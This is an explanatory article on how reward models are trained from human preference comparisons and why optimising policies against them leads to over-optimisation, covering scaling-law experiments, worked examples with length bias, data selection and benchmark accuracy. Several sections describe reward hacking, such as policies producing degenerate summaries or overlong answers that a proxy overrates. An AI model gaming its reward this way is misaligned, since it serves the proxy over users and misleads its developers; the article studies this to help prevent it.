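# Narrow preference data and reward hacking in reward models

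## How reward models are trained and why optimising them can go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because adjusting a large AI system takes far more judgements than people can supply. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

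RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers train on the result of that check. They still use preferences for qualities that nobody knows how to write a checker for.

A reward model learns from human judgements of only a small sample of the answers that a language model could give. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, even if the sample contained nothing like them. If the reward model badly overrates some unusual kind of answer, the policy tends to learn to give it.

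### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set the pattern in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), using video games and simulated robots. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that people declined to compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

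For language models, the comparisons are between answers rather than clips. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so collecting pairs takes little work, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training sample in ways that fail on new examples. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers wanted variety in the prompts. Each annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons. Language models can also do the comparing, and Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of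 Reward Models*, review many projects that use them, largely to save money. Each comparison, by a person or a model, produces a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the preferred one.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every answer a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

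P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, so developers set the zero point by convention. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e, about 2.7.

| Reward gap | Share of annotators who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
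| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training then searches for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For a pair in which the annotator preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

−ln σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ is the logistic function. If the model puts the preferred answer three points ahead, the loss is 0.05. A tie costs 0.69, and three points in the wrong direction cost 3.05. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to bring the average down over all pairs. No term in that average concerns an answer outside the labelled pairs. The network returns a score for such an answer all the same, and the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

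### Clear and close comparisons

A comparison is clear when the true reward gap between the two answers is large and close when it is small, with no sharp border between the two. The true gap is the one that would reproduce how annotators actually choose. At a gap of 3, about 95% of annotators choose the better answer, so a single label is nearly always right. At a gap of 0.1, only 52.5% do, so a single label is little better than a coin toss. A half-trained reward model can be wrong about which pairs are close.

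Real datasets mix both kinds. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, which is an average over the mixture. *Llama 2* separates pairs by how strongly the annotator preferred one response. On unseen safety comparisons, Meta's safety reward model picked the annotator's choice 94.3% of the time when the annotator had called it "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Its held-out accuracy (the share of unseen pairs that it orders as the annotators did) was 64.5% over the whole test set. This overall figure depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains, so on its own it is a weak measure of the model's quality.

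### Optimising the policy

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. To compute it, take the answers that the policy now gives and average the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. The coefficient λ (papers often write β) sets the price of moving away.

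The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that maximising the learned reward alone can exploit the reward model's errors. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

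The policy that maximises the objective exactly multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A smaller λ therefore increases the effect of scoring errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the mistake multiplies that answer's odds against a correctly scored rival by 2.7 when λ = 1 and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. A point earned through real quality has the same effect, because the formula uses only the total score.

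Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that does not change the policy's weights. The system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward model score. The method's KL divergence from the starting policy has a standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, so researchers can plot it on the same axis as reinforcement learning.

Stiennon and colleagues showed early on, using human labels, that optimising too hard against a reward model makes the results worse. They trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the posters. Light optimisation helped, but with more of it people liked the summaries less and less while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. For a post by a 28-year-old in San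 Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised policy's summary read in part: "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries had the same quirks and often ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues had warned that their comparisons came from a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries", which presumably included none like these.

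### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the score being optimised, in ways that do not serve the intended goal. A common example is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which says that a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is higher for cleaning two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom never reverses an order in this way, but such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when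 the set of policies includes every possible way of randomising between actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

That definition covers whether optimisation could do harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts it as having done harm if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

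Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward (the measure researchers use to check true quality) falls. A policy can hack the reward before this stage. For instance, it might pad its answers for a reward model that scores longer answers higher, while improving enough in other ways to keep the gold reward rising. A policy some way into over-optimisation may still be better than the one it started from, in which case it would pass Laidlaw's test. Overfitting is different because the task stays the same and only the examples change, as Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*.

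### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring how answer quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model takes an enormous number of labels if humans do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a policy against them, and recorded the gold score throughout.

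Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold reward R from the starting policy's level. The curves that fitted were

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement erodes. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses the whole gain by d = α/β. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or roughly 150 samples per prompt, and would lose the whole gain at about 24 million. Between those two points, the policy is over-optimised because quality has fallen from its peak, but it has not hacked its reward in Laidlaw's sense because quality is still above its starting level.

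Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models did better. β shrank smoothly as their parameter count grew, so the peak came later and was higher. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have done, although the researchers suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

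More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on unseen pairs only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect.

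For the gold reward to fall rather than level off, the proxy must err systematically as answers move away from the training data. Random error alone would not cause a fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with a higher proxy score still raises the gold reward on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example of systematic error. Longer answers may be better throughout the labelled sample, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher beyond the sample's range, even past the point where extra length stops helping. They expected failures of this kind to account for most of β.

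The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by construction, so it leaves out a separate source of failure, which is labels that miss what people want. This is a large limit, and a riddle from the paper's appendix illustrates it. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. This drop is an example of over-optimisation, although single prompts are noisy and most do not follow the average curve so closely. At n = 30,000, however, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, so within the experiment it counts as a better answer than the sponge.

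### How many pairs, and which

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provided the missing scaling law for data. It repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192 grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so there is stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows the square root.

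They also proved a bound in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of K or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller. Once K passes log M, further optimisation therefore brings no more gain and may do harm. Doubling the attainable gain requires raising M to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The simplified model is pessimistic because a label in it gives no information about answers outside its pair, whereas real reward models do generalise. Still, the measured growth was about as slow as the bound suggests. The trend also held when the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which flipped a third of them.

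If labelling more pairs helps so little, the choice of pairs deserves attention, but neither experiment tested it. Both teams labelled answers from a policy before optimisation, and neither selected pairs by their reward gap. Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. A developer usually knows something about them, and can ask for clear comparisons or close ones, or wait and label what the policy produces halfway through training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimisation that queries the proxy where preference data constrain it poorly. This suggests that the choice of pairs should matter a good deal for whether the score stays reliable under optimisation.

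## The comparison with overfitting in classification

A stock example of badly chosen training data in machine learning is a set of wolf and husky photographs in which nearly all the wolves, and hardly any of the huskies, stand on snow. An image classifier trained to tell the two apart can learn the rule "snow means wolf", because that rule gets almost every photograph right. It will then label a husky on a ski slope as a wolf. Reward models can fail in the same way. If the better answer in nearly every labelled pair is also the longer one, a reward model can learn to order the pairs by length alone, and it will then overrate long answers that are bad.

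*From Approximation to Emergence* reduces the problem to a toy model. Every input has a core feature, which always matches the correct label, and a shortcut feature, which matches it with a probability that depends on the data's source. If the shortcut matches, say, 98% of the time in all the training data, a network may well rely on it, especially if it is easier to learn than the core feature. More data from the same sources does not help, because the shortcut works there too, but data from sources with a different match rate can.

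"Overfitting" is a loose name for this, because the snow rule also works on new photographs from the same source, so a random held-out test set would not expose it. Deng and Yang (2024) call the version in preference data "data-induced reward hacking", and they also use length as their example.

### Where the analogy stops

A classifier does not affect which photographs it is tested on, including how many show huskies on ski slopes. A reward model does affect its inputs, because they come from a policy that is trained to score highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training pushes the policy towards both kinds of answer. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

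Selecting the highest-scoring answer can turn a rare error into a frequent one. A classifier that badly misjudges one input in a thousand is still right 99.9% of the time. Suppose a reward model misjudges answers at the same rate and scores the misjudged ones above all others. If the system draws 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a misjudged answer with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With the same reward model and only 10 answers, the probability is about 1%.

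*From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on answers from the distribution that generated the comparison data and on answers from the optimised policy. Developers who hold back part of their dataset for testing measure only performance on the original distribution. Performance on the policy's answers depends on how far they optimise the policy, so a reward model has a different gap for every policy.

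The same book presents a classical bound by Ben-David and collaborators for a classifier that people train on one distribution (the source) and use on another (the target):

target error ≤ source error + ½ × discrepancy + joint error

The discrepancy reflects how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the type in use can change from source to target. The joint error is the lowest total error on source and target that any single classifier of that type can reach. Picking the preferred answer of a pair is a two-way classification, so the bound also covers reward models. The discrepancy for the husky classifier depends on where people use it, while for a reward model it tends to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. The joint error is small only if one rule fits the annotators' choices on both old and new answers.

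Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation more sharply. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data, whereas an over-optimised policy scores higher on validation prompts too, but the score has diverged from what users want. Lambert therefore calls over-optimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

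That is right about the policy but only partly right about the reward model, because a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers has failed to generalise. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels were correct by construction, but the gold reward still fell.

An experiment at Anthropic, which Lambert also describes, supports the same conclusion. Researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the score from the model used for optimisation were no longer matched by gains in the score from the other. Errors specific to one model are the more likely cause, because a bias among the annotators, such as a weakness for flattery, would appear in both halves of the data and raise both scores. The test cannot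 detect errors that both models share.

### A worked example with accuracy and length

A reward model with two weights is enough to show how narrow data fail. Let

score = w_a × accuracy + w_l × length

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is in hundreds of words, so that a one-word answer has a length of roughly 0. Training sets the two weights from comparisons.

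Suppose every labelled pair compares a correct answer of length 1 with a wrong answer of length 0, and annotators always choose the correct one. The loss depends only on the reward gap, w_a + w_l, where w_a is the weight on correctness and w_l the weight on length. Weights of 4 and 0 therefore fit exactly as well as 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. If training starts from zero, every step raises both weights equally, because the two answers differ by 1 in both features. If it stops at 2 and 2, held-out accuracy on pairs of this kind is perfect, but a wrong answer of length 5 scores 10, while a correct answer of length 1 scores 4. A policy optimised with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer against the short correct one by e^6, or about 400.

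Adding pairs in which the correct answer has length 1 and the wrong answer has length 5 fixes this. Their gap is w_a − 4w_l, which is −6 at the current weights, so the loss is large and training corrects the weights quickly. For both kinds of pair to have a gap of 4, w_a must be 4 and w_l must be 0. The added pairs are as clear to annotators as the old ones, but they help because the longer answer in them is the worse one.

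Now suppose every pair is close. All the answers are correct, their lengths lie between 1 and 2, and longer is slightly better. Both answers in every pair are equally accurate, so w_a cancels out and the labels contain no information about it. If w_a starts at zero, it stays there, and the reward model gives wrong answers the same scores as correct ones of equal length.

The length weight is wrong in a different way. Let the true contribution of length L be −0.02(L − 4)², which rises up to length 4 and falls after that. Between lengths 1 and 2 it rises by 0.1, so training sets w_l to about 0.1. The reward model then scores an answer of length 20 about 1.8 points above an answer of length 2, although the longer answer is actually about 5 points worse.

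Even the small upward trend takes many labels to establish. At a gap of 0.1, annotators choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, which is 2.5 percentage points above chance. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error with n labels is 0.98/√n, which falls to 2.5 points at about 1,540 labels. With that many labels, the result has only a 50% chance of reaching significance.

It is practically impossible to learn from these pairs that the trend will reverse. The true gap shrinks only from 0.055 between lengths 1 and 1.5 to 0.045 between lengths 1.5 and 2, and detecting that decrease would take about 600,000 labels.

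Adding two kinds of clear-cut pairs repairs this dataset. Pairs of a correct and a wrong answer of equal length determine the weight on accuracy. Pairs of correct answers of lengths 2 and 20 show that length eventually hurts, and their true gap is 5, so a single label is right more than 99% of the time. However, a single weight on length cannot make the score rise and then fall, so the formula also needs another term, such as a weight on length squared. Lambert lists the error from a missing term, which more data cannot fix, as approximation error, separate from the estimation error of a reward model that overfits its training set.

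| Labelled pair | Reward gap in the formula | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, length 1; wrong, length 0 | w_a + w_l | Only the sum of the weights |
| Correct, length 1; wrong, length 5 | w_a − 4w_l | Both weights, if combined with the row above |
| Correct, length 2; correct, length 1 | w_l | The length trend from 1 to 2, after many labels |
| Correct, length 2; wrong, length 2 | w_a | The weight on accuracy |
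| Correct, length 2; correct, length 20 | −18w_l | Whether length still helps far outside the range |

Real reward models have billions of weights and start from a language model that already represents much about correctness, so they are unlikely to ignore accuracy entirely. But an answer has far more than two features, and any two that always vary together in the data pose the same problem.

### What classification research found about easy and hard examples

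Classification researchers face a choice similar to the one between clear and close pairs, and they have studied it for longer. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sorted training examples by how a language model learned them. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability the model gave the correct label. They called the mean of these probabilities the example's confidence and their standard deviation its variability. Most examples were easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. A smaller group was hard to learn, and the model repeatedly got them wrong. A third group, which they called ambiguous, had high variability.

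The team then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. One dataset was WinoGrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two nouns. On an independently built test, a model trained on the most ambiguous third scored 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for one trained on all the data, 85.6% for a random third, and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence. On new examples from WinoGrande itself, the model trained on all the data scored higher than the one trained on the most ambiguous third, 79.7% to 78.7%. Results on three other datasets were similar.

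However, the model stayed at chance when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of the data, while it learned successfully from random samples of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples restored learning, and the model then beat one trained on a random sample when tested on WinoGrande. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) also reports that small ambiguous datasets performed worse.

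"Ambiguous" here describes the model's predictions, not the annotators' opinions, so this may not be a case for using close comparisons with a few clear ones mixed in. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the model's predictions with annotator agreement on a dataset with five annotators per example. Annotators agreed more on examples where the model's confidence was higher, and once confidence was known, the variability of its predictions added little information about agreement. The examples that divide people, as close comparisons do, are therefore mostly low-confidence ones.

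Labelling errors are also concentrated among the low-confidence examples. The team built a simple error detector that used only confidence, and re-annotated a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of those it passed. In another dataset the figures were 76% and 4%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measured how much each input helps a given model predict its label, and the hard-to-learn examples scored lowest.

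Whether to keep easy or hard examples also depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear classifier that learns from a "teacher", another linear classifier that labels every input correctly. Inputs are easy if they lie far from the teacher's boundary and hard if they lie near it. When examples are scarce, keeping the easy ones gives lower error because they show roughly where the boundary is. When examples are plentiful, that rough position is already clear, and keeping the hard ones helps refine it. The paper reports the same switch for an image network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the data needed, and one such network did as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. Reward models also start from pretrained networks, so hard examples may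 become the better choice for them even with a fairly small dataset.

Two of Sorscher and colleagues' cautions also apply to preference data. The first is that finding the hard examples requires a model that already knows roughly where the boundary is. If that model's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of the examples does not help, even with unlimited data, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Using a half-trained reward model to find close pairs presents the same difficulty. The second is that selecting examples by difficulty can worsen the imbalance between classes. This happened with every difficulty measure the team tried on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and accuracy suffered until they rebalanced the classes. Choosing preference pairs by reward gap alone might similarly leave few examples of some kinds of answer.

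Sorscher and colleagues assume a teacher that never makes a mistake, which poorly describes annotators facing a near-tie. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, drew the training labels from a boundary that could be tilted away from the true one. They proved that with ample data and a reliable way to judge difficulty, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are excellent, and keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor. A tilted boundary mislabels the inputs between it and the true boundary, and far fewer easy examples than hard ones lie there. In their simulations, training on everything was best in three of the four cases, and selecting hard examples was best only in the fourth, when data were abundant and the labels were good.

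The theory may explain why training on more data sometimes lowers and sometimes raises a language model's score in mathematical reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 difficult, carefully chosen examples and 53.3% after training on the 59,000 from which they came. On the hardest AIME questions, however, the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the starting model generates good solutions to most questions but poor ones to the hardest. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the datasets differed in more than size.

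Close comparisons have poor labels almost by definition, which counts against them under Dohmatob and colleagues' result. But the errors in those labels are largely random, so repeated labelling averages them out. Collecting more labels from a tilted boundary does not correct the tilt.

A larger obstacle to applying any of these results to reward models is that a classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of a boundary, and it is least likely to misclassify inputs far from that boundary. Optimisation drives a policy towards extreme scores, where the reward model may have no labelled answers to learn from. Human preferences, unlike a linear teacher, do not guarantee that a trend continues at those extremes. Classification research is therefore a good guide to learning an ordering efficiently from a given kind of answer, but it is weak evidence of whether the ordering stays accurate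 under optimisation. Experiments on preference pairs are better evidence of that.

### Held-out accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

In the worked example, a reward model with perfect held-out accuracy preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely accuracy and policy quality correlate. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of proxy and gold. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs. They also calculated the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

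The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, run here without a KL penalty. Accuracy is therefore good enough to separate strong reward models from bad ones, but much less useful for choosing between two decent ones, because reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

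If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine the degree of over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues derived the curve this assumption implies, but some of their results were far from it. The gold reward barely dropped during optimisation with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. This suggests that some errors were systematic, and a systematic error lowers accuracy no more than a harmless one does.

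The choice of test pairs also mattered. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, it was most predictive when they compared the best answers with middling ones, presumably because PPO pushed the policy further, which made the order among good answers matter more. Taking the test answers from the model about to be optimised did not consistently help. This is slight evidence against the view that the policy's own answers matter most, but these were its answers before optimisation.

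All ten reward models were trained on the same pairs and differed only in label noise. No model had narrower data than another, so the experiment did not test the failure in the worked example. Accuracy may well be less predictive when reward models are trained on different pairs.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 14 reward models built by other groups, so their training data differed. They worked mainly on mathematics, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold reward. For each model they ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024 and fitted curves to the proxy and gold rewards. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They then built 16 test sets from the same problems and tested how well accuracy on each one tracked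 this measure. The table gives the results as r², where 1 means accuracy tracks the measure perfectly and 0 means it does not track it at all, for the two policies they used, Mistral-7B (tuned for mathematics) and Llama-3-8B.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
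| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and accuracy on it was almost useless as a guide. The section's human-written solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments), while its machine-written ones average 407. A reward model can get many of these pairs right by preferring short answers, just as a preference for long answers was enough to order the clear pairs in the worked example. The variety of wrong solutions also mattered, since replacing three different ones with three rewordings of one lowered r² from 0.92 to 0.21 for Mistral-7B.

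So accuracy can predict over-optimisation well, as long as the test pairs are varied and the two sides do not differ in some irrelevant way. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes an earlier benchmark that showed the same contrast. Results on its one-against-many comparisons tracked the quality of optimised policies closely, while results on RewardBench tracked it only weakly.

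The evidence is thinner outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues' design also beat existing benchmarks on code. On safety, its rank correlation with policy quality was above 0.6, but the r² was not significant. The test sets that best tracked over-optimisation were also not the best at predicting PPO results. One with an r² of about 0.9 for over-optimisation reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83.

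Reward models may also overfit in the ordinary sense. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suspected that part of the recent progress on benchmarks came from overfitting, so they systematically altered benchmark inputs to test how robust the scores were. They also trained reward models to be more robust and used them to align language models. The language models' answers won up to 59% of comparisons against answers from models aligned with a standard reward model, where 50% would mean no difference.

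## The view that coverage decides whether a reward model is safe to optimise

Coverage is how well the labelled pairs represent the answers that a policy might give, especially after optimisation. On one view, reward hacking is almost entirely a coverage problem, because reward models go wrong where they have little data and optimisation takes the policy there. The practical advice in the book *From Approximation to Emergence* is a mild form of this view: preference optimisation is safer when the comparisons cover the answers that the policy is likely to give afterwards. Other researchers have proved stronger results about how little missing data it takes to ruin a policy and about cases in which no dataset is good enough.

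### A single wrong label

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reduced the problem to three options in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

At a true gap of 1, annotators choose the better option 73% of the time. Option 1 therefore beats option 2 in about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the gap that best fits those labels is ln(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. Options 1 and 3 are compared only once, and the annotator picks option 3 with probability 0.27. If that happens, there are no opposing labels to balance the choice, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as training widens the gap in option 3's favour and never reaches a minimum. The fitted reward of option 3 is then unbounded, and a policy that maximises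 the fitted reward always chooses option 3, which has a true reward of 0.

If the annotator picks option 1 instead, the model exaggerates in the other direction, lowering option 3's score relative to option 1 without limit. That mistake is harmless because option 3 really is worse.

With a KL penalty, the example also produces the rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose the label is wrong and training stops when option 3 scores 5 points above option 1. Suppose also that the starting policy chooses option 3 once in a thousand times and otherwise chooses options 1 and 2 equally often. Its average true reward is 0.50. As λ falls to about 1.3, the policy shifts from option 2 to option 1 and the true reward rises to 0.64. At λ = 0.5, the policy almost always chooses option 3 and the true reward is 0.02.

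The 27% risk is for a single rare answer, and a language model has a great many of them. If ten options with a true reward of 0 are each compared with option 1 once, the probability that at least one of them wins is 96%. A larger gap in true reward lowers this probability, but at a gap of 3 it is still about 38% with ten rare options and 99% with a hundred.

The example is harsher than practice in one respect because it assumes, as Aouad and colleagues' simplified model does, that a label gives no information about options outside its pair. Real reward models generalise from common answers to rare ones that resemble them. The example is therefore a better model of answers with an unusual property that few labelled pairs contain.

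The failure also develops gradually during training. Zhu and colleagues proved that after one step of training from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 461 for option 1 and 1 for option 3, so option 1 is still far ahead. They offer this as a reason why training reward models for only one or two passes through the data works well.

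### Smoothing the labels of rare pairs

Stopping early leaves the scores of common pairs half-trained too. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training goes on. Each pass has two steps:

1. Update the scores on the current labels, as usual.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the probability that the reward model now predicts for that pair.

A label starts at 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and at 0 otherwise. In the language-model experiments, each pass moved the label 70% of the way towards the model's prediction. If the model still rates the two answers as equal, a label of 1 becomes 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.51. This is roughly what happens with a rare pair. The scores barely move, so the label drifts to one half and training stops pushing the two scores apart. With a common pair, the scores can reach the right gap before the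 labels have changed much.

This depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. For a pair with some labels on each side, the equations that describe the process have only one resting point, where both answers score the same. If smoothing ran for long enough, it would also erase the true difference between options 1 and 2.

Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. In the one random seed they ran, smoothing led to the best option and ordinary fitting led to over-optimisation. They also used a gold model of 6 billion parameters to label pairs of chatbot answers, and trained reward models of up to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. The gold reward of policies trained against them fell within a few thousand steps, but with smoothing it kept rising.

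The language-model experiment did not vary coverage, so the gain may have come from softening noisy labels on all pairs, not only rare ones. Zhu and colleagues trace both overfitting and over-optimisation to random variation in the labels, but they acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Smoothing would not correct a bias that appears in thousands of labels.

### Low error and high regret

This kind of failure can happen without an unlucky label. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a low average error guarantees a good policy, whatever the cause of the remaining errors. They measured each policy by its regret, the share of the attainable true reward that it forgoes, which ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

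Their central definition concerns the data distribution, meaning how often each prompt-answer pair appears in the training data. It uses two chosen limits, ε on the reward model's average error, as a share of the range of true rewards, and L on regret. A data distribution is safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to an optimal policy with regret below L. This standard is strict because a single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

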